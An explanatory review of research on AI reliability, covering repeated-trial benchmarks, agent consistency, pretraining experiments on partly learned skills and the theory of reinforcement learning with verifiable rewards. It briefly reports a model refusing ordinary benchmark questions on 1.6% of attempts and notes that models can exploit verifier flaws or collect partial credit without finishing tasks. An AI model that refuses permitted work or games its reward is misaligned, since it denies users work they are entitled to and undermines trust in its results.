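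Most of the failures involve pictures. Kelly and colleagues used Claude Fable 5.2 to sort the wrong answers by cause, and it attributed 73% to errors of visual perception. The two largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). Gemini 4 Carbon, acting as a second judge, chose the same cause in 84% of cases. In 40% of the cases that Claude labelled, the answer was close, either off by one or wrong in a single element.

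A few failures had little to do with the question. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6% of attempts, which lowered its family pass^4 by 4.4 points. Smaller models sometimes failed simple text tasks, and in 42 of 132 such cases the model worked out the right result but gave a different final answer.

### What extra reasoning fixes

Many current models can reason at length before they answer, and users can choose how much they reason. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort, its family pass^4 rose from 63.1% to 80.5%. Nearly all of the improvement was outside vision. The score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on maths and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. Across all 18 models, more reasoning added an average of 28.5 points on prompts with strict constraints, but only 1.9 on counting objects in pictures.

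The text results are a good example of an overhang that closes without any training. With the same weights, Gemini 4 Carbon went from failing almost half of the maths and rule-following families to failing very few. On the vision tasks, the model has more likely misread the picture, and thinking longer doesn't correct that.

Not every model gains this much. Claude Sonnet 5.5 improved from 35.3% to 67.6% overall, while Gemini 4 Neon did no better at its highest setting than at its lowest. A little reasoning can also produce most of the gain. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% with reasoning switched off, 36.6% at low effort and 44.7% at high effort.

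### Two years of agents

Humanity's First Exam uses single questions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested agents on longer tasks and examined how reliability has changed over time. They ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. One benchmark was GAIA, whose 165 tasks require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The other was the airline part of τ-bench. They used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the other 24 contain errors, such as wrong answer keys or ambiguous instructions.

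Each agent tried every task five times. To measure whether it got the same outcome each time, Rabanser and colleagues used this formula:

outcome consistency = the average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

Here p̂ is the share of the five runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. It also scores 1 if all five fail, because the formula measures whether the outcome is the same each time.

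Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions on each run but in a different order.

Random sampling can't explain all of this variation. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, which makes the software pick the most likely token every time. Small differences still remain because computers round numbers differently depending on how busy the server is, and one changed token can lead an agent to take different actions.

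Outcome consistency is one of twelve measures in the study. Others measure how well an agent handles faulty tools and whether its stated confidence matches its results. An overall score, excluding safety, rose only slightly over 24 months. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both.

Recent models have become better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but on GAIA they have not become noticeably better at identifying which tasks they got wrong. A user who knew which answers were wrong could still use an unreliable model by checking those answers and trusting the rest.

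The consistency formula can penalise improvement, so the slow progress on this measure needs careful interpretation. Suppose an agent used to fail a task every time and now succeeds in four runs out of five. Its consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0.36, although most users would call it more dependable. If its true success rate is now 80%, its chance of succeeding in all five runs (pass^5) has risen from zero to 33%. Using only five runs also distorts the score. A task with a true success rate of 50% should score zero, but it scores 0.2 on average because five runs can't split evenly between success and failure.

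Results are more encouraging on a measure that counts only successes, at least for easy questions. On Humanity's First Exam, family pass^4 was 54.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 79.1% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 86.9% for GPT-6.2 Sol. The researchers used none of these three models to select the prompts.

### Whether capability brings reliability

Rabanser and colleagues address the objection that reliability may follow from better models without any special effort. They accept that this is true in the limit, since a model that always succeeds is also consistent. But they note that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and they expect this to continue for the foreseeable future because researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve.

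The main argument for measuring consistency as well as accuracy is that accuracy doesn't show how a model fails. If a model always fails on the same tasks, developers can identify those tasks and avoid using it for them. They can't do that with an equally accurate model that fails on different tasks each time. How much this matters depends on the job. Coding assistants became widely used despite being unreliable because programmers check the code before it takes effect. But an agent that works alone and fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be unusable.

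Humanity's First Exam gives the objection some support. Ranking its 18 models by pass@1 instead of family pass^4 would swap only two neighbouring pairs, so accuracy predicts the order of reliability almost exactly. Models with the same accuracy may still differ in reliability. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, two earlier models, both score between 81% and 82% on single attempts, but their family pass^4 is 47.3% and 39.0%. The margin of error on each is about eight points, so this difference is uncertain.

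On easy questions, accuracy and reliability seem to rise together. Rabanser and colleagues' results suggest that the link is looser for agents on open-ended tasks, but their evidence is limited to two benchmarks, one with just 26 tasks, and one set of agent software per benchmark. Setting the temperature to zero may also have made the agents look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use. The newest models in the study date from mid-2026, before GPT-6 and Gemini 4.

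### Abilities hidden by wording and length limits

A model that fails a task on every repeated run may still succeed if the task is worded differently. Rabanser and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task, then dividing an agent's accuracy on the paraphrases by its accuracy on the original. Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The agents handled broken tools well by comparison, even with faults injected into 20% of tool calls.

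Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the structure of the task explains the difference between the benchmarks. An airline agent has a short list of possible actions, so a slightly different reading of the request usually leads to the same action. On GAIA, a different reading can lead to a different web search, and every later step builds on its results. Five runs of a single wording can therefore understate how much an agent's results will vary among real users, who phrase their requests differently.

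In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) reports a much larger effect from a single instruction to answer briefly. Hakim ran 31 open models on 1,485 benchmark problems and found 115 on which small models did better than large ones. On those problems, with an ordinary prompt, four larger models averaged 40.2% and three small ones averaged 84.4%. When Hakim asked for short responses, for example under 50 words on maths problems, the larger models gained 26.3 points and the small ones lost 3.1. On the grade-school maths problems in the set, the larger models overtook the small ones.

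Hakim takes this as proof that large models have abilities that standard prompts hide. That is probably right for some of the 115 problems, since the larger models answered them correctly when told to be brief. But Hakim chose those problems because large models did badly on them, and almost any change of prompt would correct some of their wrong answers. Hakim did not test the instruction on the other 1,370 problems, where it might have done harm. Even within the selected set, it did not help the larger models catch up on BoolQ, a reading test that requires combining several sentences. The models tested, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, are also fairly old. For the newer models in Humanity's First Exam, more reasoning usually helped.

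Models sometimes fail a problem because they reach the token limit before giving a final answer. In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, Yang and Hou (2026) gave three Qwen models 150 maths problems each, with a limit of 2,048 tokens per response, and this happened in 49 of the 450 responses. An ordinary accuracy score would count these as wrong, just like completed responses with mistakes. On multiple-choice science questions with the same limit, every response included an answer.

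The token limit cut off 5 of 300 maths responses from two DeepSeek models. When Yang and Hou raised the limit to 8,192 tokens, no responses were cut off, and three of the five were correct and two were wrong. Five cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that letting a model finish its response does not always produce a correct answer.

The scoring method made an even bigger difference. When an automatic scorer compared answers by fixed rules, the DeepSeek models were 7.9 points behind the Qwen models on maths. Yang and Hou then had three language models review answers that the scorer might have wrongly rejected, and DeepSeek moved 6.9 points ahead. Some of a model's apparent unreliability can therefore come from the scorer, though the review doesn't show which models are better, because it covered 70 DeepSeek answers and only 24 from Qwen.

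## Pretraining experiments on why a skill is learned only partly

Repeated trials show how often a model succeeds, but not why it learned a skill only partly. To study the causes, researchers train many small models and change one thing at a time. Some experiments vary how often a task appears in the training data, while others vary only the random seed, a number that determines a model's starting weights and sometimes the order of its training data.

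### How often a task appears

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of frequency in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They pretrained OLMo models, whose code and training data are public, at sizes from 4 million to 4 billion parameters. The models trained on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, into which the researchers inserted artificial tasks that were very unlikely to occur there already.

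The tasks use 100 random tokens, each assigned a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model is given two of these tokens and has to predict a third that shows whether the first has the lower value. In "address analyze pony", for example, "pony" means that "address" has a lower value than "analyze". In the addition task, the model has to add the two values, drop any hundreds and predict the token with the resulting value. Half of the 10,000 pairs never appeared in training, so a model could get those right only by working out how the tokens relate to each other.

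The tasks appeared between once every ten batches and about 1,000 times per batch. A batch, the text a model processes in one training step, was about 4 million tokens in the main comparison runs. When the comparison task appeared 10 to 100 times per batch, models of every size learned it in much the same way, though smaller ones needed more data. At one instance per batch, the smaller models stopped improving one by one while the larger ones continued. Even at that rate, the whole run included about 50,000 instances, or ten for each pair in the training set, so the small models had not simply lacked examples.

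On the addition task, only the larger models, at the higher frequencies, suddenly became able to add pairs they had not seen.

### Learning and forgetting

Huang and colleagues attribute this to competition for space inside the model. They worked out the theory on much simpler models that learn 32 regression tasks (predicting some numbers from others) at once. Each task consists of several features, and a model of width N has room for N of them. Each feature has a utility:

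utility = frequency of the task × how much the feature reduces the error on that task

A fully trained model keeps the N features with the highest utility.

Suppose task A makes up 90% of the data and has two features, which reduce its error by 1 and 0.25. Task B makes up the other 10% and has one feature, which reduces its error by 1. Weighted by each task's share of the data, the features' utilities are 0.9 and 0.225 for A and 0.1 for B. A model with room for two features therefore learns both of A's and never learns B's, while a model with room for three learns all of them. If B's share of the data rises to 25%, its feature has a utility of 0.25 and A's second feature has only 0.19, so the smaller model learns B's feature instead of A's second.

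Whenever B appears, training does move the small model's weights towards B, but the steps spent on A then move them back. In the simplest case, with a single neuron, about e^(−2ηG) of the change remains after G steps on A, where η is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.01, 82% remains after ten steps and 14% after a hundred.

In one experiment with the regression models, the researchers withheld the rarest task for 1,280 steps at a time, then showed many examples of it at once. Narrow models partly learned the task each time but lost it before the next batch of examples, while wide models retained enough to build on. In a separate test, training for ten times as long did not help narrow models with tasks they lacked the capacity to learn.

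The evidence for the full cycle of learning, forgetting and relearning comes from the regression models, but the OLMo models behaved consistently with it. Showing them 100 instances of the comparison task at once every 100 batches led to higher error than showing one instance per batch, although the total was the same. Larger models also retained more between these bursts.

Huang and colleagues then measured how closely each change to the weights matched the change that would help the task most. A match of 1 means the two changes point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. When the task appeared, the match was 0.08 in the 1-billion-parameter model. In the 300-million-parameter model it averaged 0.04, with variation as large as the average. In the 20-million-parameter model, noise from ordinary text hid the task's effect and kept moving the weights that the task relied on.

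### Showing the task more often

Huang and colleagues suggest that making a task more frequent might teach it more efficiently than making the model larger. Their runs show that higher frequency helps, but they did not compare the efficiency of the two approaches.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this remedy in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They mixed invented biographies, with facts such as a person's birth city and employer, into web text and trained Pythia models on the mixture. When biographies made up 25% of the data or less, a model with 70 million parameters memorised facts about almost none of the 320,000 people. Its recall improved steadily only above 30%. Longer training barely helped, and at a share of 20% the model still recalled almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. Larger models needed a smaller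 share of biographies in the data.

Gu and colleagues then removed some of the biographies at random, so that each remaining one appeared more often. The models memorised significantly more biographies, even though the data contained fewer. Adding more compact versions of the facts to the data also increased the number memorised.

These shares are far higher than the frequencies in the OLMo experiments, probably because every biography contains unrelated facts, while the comparison task depends on one ordering of 100 tokens. But the thresholds are not limited to memorising facts, since Gu and colleagues found similar ones for calculating the slope of a line. For someone preparing targeted training data, both studies suggest that the concentration of examples matters as well as the total. A developer who spread a fixed set of examples thinly through a long training run might get very little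 from them. (Adding examples after pretraining is a different method, with its own evidence.)

Repeating the same examples also has drawbacks. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with repetition, small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) began to learn a task sooner. In the paper's theoretical model, though, this benefit was temporary and learning was slower in the long run. More realistic models can also overfit, doing well on the repeated examples but worse on new ones. Writing new examples of the task should reduce that risk.

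### Same size, different seeds

Frequency can't be the whole explanation, because models of the same size can learn different skills from the same data. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds per size. In one test, the model sees a string of numbers, followed by the same string without its last number, and has to supply the missing number. Some of the smaller models did not learn this within 143,000 training steps. All ten models with 160 million parameters learned it, as did all ten with 410 million. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied between seeds.

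*Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a plain-language account of the study, describes a 410-million-parameter model whose probability of giving the right number stayed near zero for most of training, then rose to about 0.6 in a very short interval. The public Pythia suite includes a copy of each model only every 1,000 steps for most of training, so the researchers can't tell how sudden the change was within that interval.

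The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that sets how much the model uses each earlier token to predict the next one. A model has many attention heads, each with its own pattern. Before the jump, two of the important heads spread their attention roughly evenly. Afterwards, one focused on the previous token and the other on the token to copy.

Baherwani and colleagues tested whether these patterns caused the improvement by copying the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the model just after the jump into the version saved just before it. This closed most of the performance gap between the two. The earlier version had apparently already learned most of the other steps and lacked mainly the attention patterns. However, the researchers chose the heads that helped most on the same example they used for the test, so the effect would probably be weaker on new examples.

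Zucchet and colleagues offer an explanation for the long wait and the sudden jump. At first, a model spreads its attention over every token, so the relevant one has little influence and the model is slow to learn how to use it. Until the model can use the token, focusing on it brings little benefit. Once the model starts to get better at both focusing on the token and using it, each improvement speeds up the other. In their simplified model, the wait grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text. Larger models may have an advantage because they have more attention heads, any of which might find the right pattern.

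Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied many more seeds in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. Pretraining a large model dozens of times would cost too much, so they took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, and reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values. They then retrained it on different mixes of news articles and multiple-choice questions, repeating the reset and retraining 80 times for each mix.

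When questions made up 5% of the data, most versions scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, the versions split into one group near zero and another at or above 25%, the score for random guessing. Above 20%, all 80 versions scored around 25% or better. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B reached that level in every run with only 10%. The two groups also appeared in a continuous measure of error, so pass-or-fail scoring did not create them.

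The groups therefore differed mostly in answer format, a skill that people expect a little targeted data to fix. Raising the share of relevant examples from 10% to just over 20% made the models use the format reliably across seeds. However, these models were relearning a skill that the reset had damaged, which may be easier than learning it for the first time.

### Abilities that ordinary prompts don't reach

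*Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) found that a model can have an ability before any ordinary prompt brings it out. The researchers trained small image generators on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, and tested them on small blue circles, a combination missing from the training data. Partway through training, they could get the right image by changing the model's internal representations directly, but the ordinary prompt worked only after more training.

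Park and colleagues compare this to the distinction in cognitive science between competence (having an ability) and performance (using it in a particular situation). They suggest that generative models in general may acquire hidden abilities this way, but their evidence comes from image generators trained on simple data.

If the same is true of language models, a model could fail a task 10,000 times with an ordinary prompt and still have most of what it needs to solve it. It is hard to tell whether an intervention reveals an ability or supplies it. The attention experiment on Pythia partly revealed the ability and partly supplied it, because it gave the earlier model patterns that only the later one had learned.

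### How all-or-nothing learning can produce partial success

The average success rate across training seeds can differ from the success rate of any single model across repeated attempts. If eight of ten seeds learn a skill perfectly and two never learn it, the average is 80%, but each model either always succeeds or always fails, so giving the two failed models more attempts would not help. Sudden learning can still leave a single model with a success rate between zero and one in several ways.

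One possible explanation is that a model's chance of success may jump abruptly from almost zero to more than half, but stop short of certainty. Baherwani and colleagues counted a skill as learned once the right token was the most likely one. If that token has a probability of 0.6, software that always picks the most likely token gets that example right every time. Ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1 gets it right 60% of the time, and four times in a row only 13% of the time.

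A model can also learn different instances of a task at different times. Baherwani and colleagues found this with copying, even though the models used many of the same attention heads for different strings. In the 410-million-parameter models, the important heads for two strings overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% for randomly chosen heads. The researchers speculate that a model may learn how to copy all at once but learn when to copy more gradually. If so, a model that fails on some strings already has the method, and further examples would mainly need to teach it when to copy.

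Some tasks have parts that a model learns one at a time. In one artificial task, Baherwani and colleagues trained a small model to produce 16 binary digits, each of which depended on three digits of the input. The model learned the output digits separately, each in a sudden step. A model that has learned 12 of them and guesses the other four will get the whole answer right on about 6% of attempts (0.5^4). Its success rate is low because it hasn't learned four of the digits, not because it is weak on all 16. Each additional digit it learns doubles that rate.

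Finally, a model may apply a rule inconsistently because it is too small. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" On the test sentences, a model that used the correct grammatical rule would score 100%, and one that used a shortcut based on word order would score 0%. Most models with six layers scored 100% and some scored zero. Models with three layers clustered around 70%, and few reached 100%. The researchers conclude that these smaller models lacked the capacity to learn either rule properly. A 70% success rate therefore doesn't necessarily make a model a promising candidate for more training. In this case, 90% of the training sentences meant to teach one rule or the other already favoured the correct one, and using a larger model helped.

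### Larger models and natural tasks

The largest language model in these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, and the attention experiments on Pythia stopped at 410 million. Leading models are much larger and would probably solve most of these artificial tasks easily. According to the theory, any model of limited size will leave out some rare or complicated skills, but nobody has shown which skills a leading model leaves out for this reason. Huang and colleagues did not test larger models or small models trained for unusually long, and they present competition for space as only one of several explanations for why size helps.

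Natural tasks are also harder to count than artificial ones, because the same task can appear in many different forms. When Gemini occasionally corrected typing errors in the DAISY transcription test, the very common habit of writing grammatical text may have interfered with the rarer one of copying mistakes exactly. Testing this would require training two otherwise identical models with different amounts of exact transcription and comparing their errors.

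Even that comparison would have to be run with several random seeds to separate the effect of the data from chance, and repeated pretraining at the largest scale is too expensive. Leading models also go through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after pretraining, which may make reliable a skill that pretraining left incomplete.

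## The theory of turning rare successes into reliable ones

A model that has only half learned a skill can still get the right answer now and then. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes right answers more frequent, and for an idealised version of the method, a short formula gives the success rate that training can reach.

### Why training multiplies the odds

Suppose a verifier gives each answer to a question a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Developers want a high average reward, but they often add a penalty for moving far from the base model, partly to stop the model from exploiting flaws in the verifier. Training then tries to maximise

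average reward − λ × KL

KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much training has changed the probabilities of the model's answers. It is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one. λ (lambda) is a positive number that sets the size of the penalty.

The best trade-off multiplies the base model's probability for every right answer by e^(1/λ), leaves the wrong answers alone, and then rescales everything to add up to one. If p is the success rate before training and q is the rate afterwards, then

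q / (1 − q) = e^(1/λ) × p / (1 − p)

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success, so training multiplies the odds by the same number wherever they start. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, writes this in terms of log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, which rise by 1/λ. (In real training, two questions with the same p can respond very differently.)

With λ at about 0.145, the odds go up 1,000 times:

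| Success rate before | Odds before | Odds after | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 250 | 99.6% |
| 1% | 0.0101 | 10.1 | 91% |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.0001% | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that starts at 1% becomes useful, but it still gets ten attempts in a row right only 39% of the time. A model that starts at 0.01% reaches only 9% after one round. If the developers then measure the penalty from the newly trained model and repeat the process, the odds multiply again and the 9% becomes 99%. A success rate of zero stays at zero however many rounds they run, because multiplying a probability of zero still gives zero.

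A success rate of exactly zero is rare, since a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any string of tokens. According to the theory, training can raise even a tiny success rate to a high one. A λ of 0.147 raises it from 1% to 90%, and a λ of 0.062 raises it from one in a million to 90%. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, describe 0.001 as the standard setting. If the theory held exactly, that setting would multiply the odds of success by e^1000, a number with more than 400 digits, and make any detectable ability almost perfectly reliable.

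The formula describes the best possible result, and real training falls far short of it. The formula assumes that the network can represent this result and that training finds it, which first requires sampling some right answers.

### What it costs to find a right answer

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. That is 100 attempts at a success rate of 1% and 10,000 at 0.01%. At 1%, there is still a 37% chance of no success in the first 100 attempts, and reaching a 95% chance of at least one success takes 299. A developer who wants 1,000 right answers to use as training examples would need about 100,000 attempts at 1% and 10 million at 0.01%.

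When RLVR compares a group of attempts at the same question, it scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from that attempt's reward. Training then makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, the average is 0.125, so the success scores +0.875 and each failure scores −0.125. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

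If a model solves a question with probability p, the chance that all G attempts in a group fail is (1 − p)^G. When p is 1%, this happens in 92% of groups of 8, 53% of groups of 64 and 28% of groups of 128, so larger groups waste fewer questions. This fits the minimum of one success in 64 or 128 attempts that Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned.

The same arithmetic applies when a model almost always succeeds. At a 99% success rate, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no failure, so the model learns nothing from them either. Finding the last few failures therefore takes about as many attempts as finding the first few successes, which makes high reliability hard to reach.

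DeepSeek trained its R1 model with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which also divides each score by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) shows that this division gives rare successes extra weight. At a success rate of p, a success has an average weight of √((1 − p)/p) and a failure has an average weight of −√(p/(1 − p)). When p is 1%, these weights are about 10 and −0.1. Training still multiplies the odds of success, but the factor now depends on the current success rate and is largest near 0% and 100%. Mroueh also proves that GRPO's success rate settles above the base model's, under mild assumptions that include a starting rate above zero. The extra weight has no effect in a group with no successes.

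*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a first serious training run on a task far beyond the base model's ability. The reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. The guide concludes that the model could not have learned the task this way even in principle, but the run shows only that successes were too rare to turn up. The effect on training was the same as if success had been impossible. The remedy was to start with easier tasks and to check before each run that some groups contained both successes and failures.

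### Ways to get past zero

The most direct way to make a rare success reliable is to fine-tune the model on demonstrations. Fine-tuning on a worked answer raises the probability of each token in it, even if the model would never have produced the answer unaided. The effect is strongest on the tokens the model had given the lowest probability. But somebody has to supply the demonstrations, and if they come from the model's own successes, each one takes an average of 1/p attempts to collect, where p is the model's success rate.

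Prakash and Buvanesh looked for remedies that use no demonstrations. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, a jumbled list of the connections in a star-shaped graph and asked it to write out the path from the centre to a particular tip. Each graph had ten branches, each ten nodes long. The model earned no reward on these graphs, and four training methods left it at zero, including three that other researchers had designed for tasks where rewards are rare. All four methods worked on a much smaller graph, which the model solved about 20% of the time before training.

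Two of the methods that failed give credit for individual steps. They score a step by generating continuations from just before and just after it and comparing how often each set succeeds. If every continuation fails, the step's score is zero. Prakash and Buvanesh then used a stronger model to write the continuations, which gave the steps non-zero scores 50–60% of the time. Training still failed, and the model often filled its answers with repeated characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the two models worked too differently for the stronger model's continuations to be a suitable measure of the other model's steps.

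Partial credit should work better when a verifier can check parts of an answer directly. Suppose a task requires 16 binary digits and the model guesses them all. If the verifier rewards only perfect answers, about one attempt in 65,000 will succeed. Counting correct digits instead will almost always produce different scores within a group of eight attempts, so training can start at once. But a model may learn to collect partial credit without ever finishing the task.

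Prakash and Buvanesh succeeded by adding easier graphs to the training data. With an equal mix of the original graphs and smaller ones that had five branches of five nodes, the model learned to solve both, using the simplest of the four methods. But the easier tasks had to exercise the right skill. When the small graphs had only two branches, the model learned to explore two branches and stop. When the branches had only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections. Neither habit helped with the original graphs. Mixing all the sizes also worked, so a developer may not need to know in advance which practice tasks will help. The evidence comes from one small model and one kind of puzzle.

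This result does not contradict the odds formula, which treats each question separately. In a real network, many tasks share the same weights, so training on one task can change the success rate on another. A rate that is effectively zero can rise if the model learns something useful from another task.

### How short tasks lead to long ones

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical analysis of a very small transformer that can already carry out each step of a calculation but has to learn which step to apply next. Rewarding only the final answer teaches it short chains of steps, but beyond a critical length, the training signal at the start is exponentially small. Demonstrations that include the intermediate steps teach it longer chains, because they correct each step separately.

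A simplified calculation shows why it helps to train on tasks of different lengths. If a model gets each step right half the time, it completes a five-step task on 3% of attempts and a 20-step task on about one in a million, so at first only the five-step task is worth training on. If that training raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model completes the 20-step task on 12% of attempts and can start learning from it too.

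A large gap in length between tasks delays success on the longer one. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will almost never complete a 500-step task. At 99% per step it succeeds 0.7% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 61% of the time. Someone who watched only the 500-step task would see a long stretch of failure and then a sudden jump, although the model had been improving throughout. Huang, Wen and colleagues prove that their simplified model behaves this way, with smooth progress when the lengths are close together and plateaus when they are far apart. They found the same pattern when they trained models to multiply numbers of different lengths.

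Developers can also choose the order of the tasks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly measures pass@k on the training questions and sorts them into five groups by difficulty. The hardest group, called Beyond, gives no useful reward signal. This group shrank over three rounds of training as some of its questions moved into groups the model could learn from.

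### Training without a verifier

All of this assumes a way to recognise a right answer. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* by Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) considers what a model can gain when nothing outside it checks its answers. They use "sharpening" more narrowly than usual, to mean training that moves a model towards the answers it is most certain of. Such training can make information already in the model easier to get out, but it can't add new information.

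In the main version of the theory, the measure of certainty is the probability that the base model gives to a whole answer. This is easy to compute for any given answer, but the most likely answer can be very hard to find. Suppose the first token is A with probability 60% and B with probability 40%. After A there are three equally likely ways to continue, and after B there is only one. The most likely complete answer starts with B and has a probability of 40%, while each answer that starts with A has a probability of 20%. Software that always picks the most likely next token will choose A and miss the most likely answer.

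A simple form of sharpening has three steps:

1. Sample N answers to each question from the base model.
2. Keep the answer to which the base model gives the highest probability.
3. Fine-tune the model on the answers kept.

This method uses a lot of computing power to sample repeatedly during training, so that the finished model can give the chosen answer in one attempt. Huang, Block and colleagues tested the selection step on seven models and six tasks, with 50 answers per question, and found that it often beat picking the most likely token at each step. Fine-tuning some of these models on the selected answers also improved their scores.

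The most important assumption behind the mathematical results is that the model's most likely answer is a good one. In the earlier example, majority voting failed because the model gave the right answer 20% of the time and its most common wrong answer 30% of the time. Perfect sharpening would make the model give that wrong answer every time, whereas RLVR with a reliable verifier and an odds multiplier of 1,000 would raise its success rate from 20% to 99.6%. Whether training helps therefore depends on how it selects the answers to reinforce, as well as on the initial success rate.

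Another assumption, coverage, is that the base model produces its most likely answer often enough for sampling to find it. Huang, Block and colleagues measure this by the average of 1/p over all questions, where p is now the probability of the most likely answer. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and looks up their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to this average. A few hard questions can make this average large. If p is 50% on nine questions and 0.1% on a tenth, the average p is 45%, but the average of 1/p is about 102.

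The model must also be flexible enough to learn the distribution of selected answers. One version of the method, based on reinforcement learning, also requires the most likely answer to be more likely than every other answer by a fixed margin. A more elaborate version searches for answers that ordinary sampling would miss. This can avoid the dependence on coverage, but it requires extra assumptions about the model's structure, and the advantage disappears in the worst case.

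### Rare answers and chains of unlikely steps

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, use the odds formula to distinguish bringing out an old ability from creating a new one. They define a quantity, named "free energy" after the physics term, that combines a penalty for bad answers with a penalty for moving away from the base model. Minimising it gives the same reweighting as before. They show that fine-tuning on demonstrations also fits this form, as long as the base model gives every demonstrated answer some probability. The choice between demonstrations and rewards therefore doesn't determine which of the two training does.

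Li and Liu focus on the set of behaviours that a model can produce in practice with a limited budget, which they call its accessible support. Some of these behaviours are already reliable. Others are rare but appear under repeated sampling, and training can amplify them, a process Li and Liu call tail reweighting. The result can look like a breakthrough. If a right answer has a probability of 0.1% and a wrong one 50%, the right answer becomes the more common of the two once training multiplies its probability relative to the wrong one by more than 500. On a test that takes only the likeliest answer, the model would then go from failure to success, even though it could already produce the right answer before training.

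Other behaviours lie behind what Li and Liu call a barrier, a series of unlikely intermediate steps that the model has to get through, as in a long proof or a program that takes many attempts to build. Rewarding finished answers doesn't help much if the model almost never finishes. They argue that crossing a barrier requires changing how the model generates attempts, for instance by saving promising partial solutions, rewarding useful steps or letting the model use tools. If the base model gives a behaviour no probability at all, reweighting the model's existing outputs can't produce it, and training has to bring in new information.

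The difference between a rare answer and a barrier is useful but not absolute, because how hard a barrier is to cross depends partly on whether anybody can check the steps. A chain of 20 steps that each succeed half the time has an overall success rate of about one in a million, and the odds formula gives the same result for it as for a single guess with that probability. But if a verifier can check each step and the model can retry from the last correct one, the chain takes two tries per step on average, or 40 in all. This doesn't help with a single guess, which has no correct part to save.

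The boundary of accessible support also depends on how many samples someone can draw. A large lab could find an answer that appears once in 100,000 attempts, but someone limited to 100 attempts is unlikely to. Li and Liu accept this, and describe accessible support as a diagnostic concept with no unique way to measure it. They make an argument and report no experiment, but suggest a test. If the base model can produce the behaviour with a larger sampling budget, a later improvement is probably reweighting.

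### Measuring how much a model had to learn

Another approach is to measure how much information a model takes from its training examples. If the model already had the ability, a few examples should be enough to show it what to do. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) defines such a measure in bits.

They explain it with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and have agreed on how to train it. Both have the training questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends Bob the first answer in a code based on the model's predictions, so that a likely answer takes few bits and a surprising one takes many. An answer with probability P costs −log₂(P) bits, which is 1 bit at 50% and 0.0145 bits at 99%. Both then train their copies on that example and move on to the next. Excess description length (EDL) compares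 the total cost with what the final model would need for the same number of new answers:

EDL = total bits sent for n training answers − n × average bits per new answer with the final model

Two models might start at 50% on yes-or-no questions, train on 1,000 examples and end up giving the right answer a probability of 99%. If the first jumps to 99% after four examples, its EDL is about 4 bits. If the second makes the same jump only after 500, its EDL is about 493 bits. Their scores before and after training are identical, but the first model probably had the ability already, while the second probably had to learn it.

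A model trained on random answers can memorise them, but that doesn't help it predict new ones, so the EDL is close to zero. A large EDL therefore indicates that the model has learned something general rather than merely trained for a long time.

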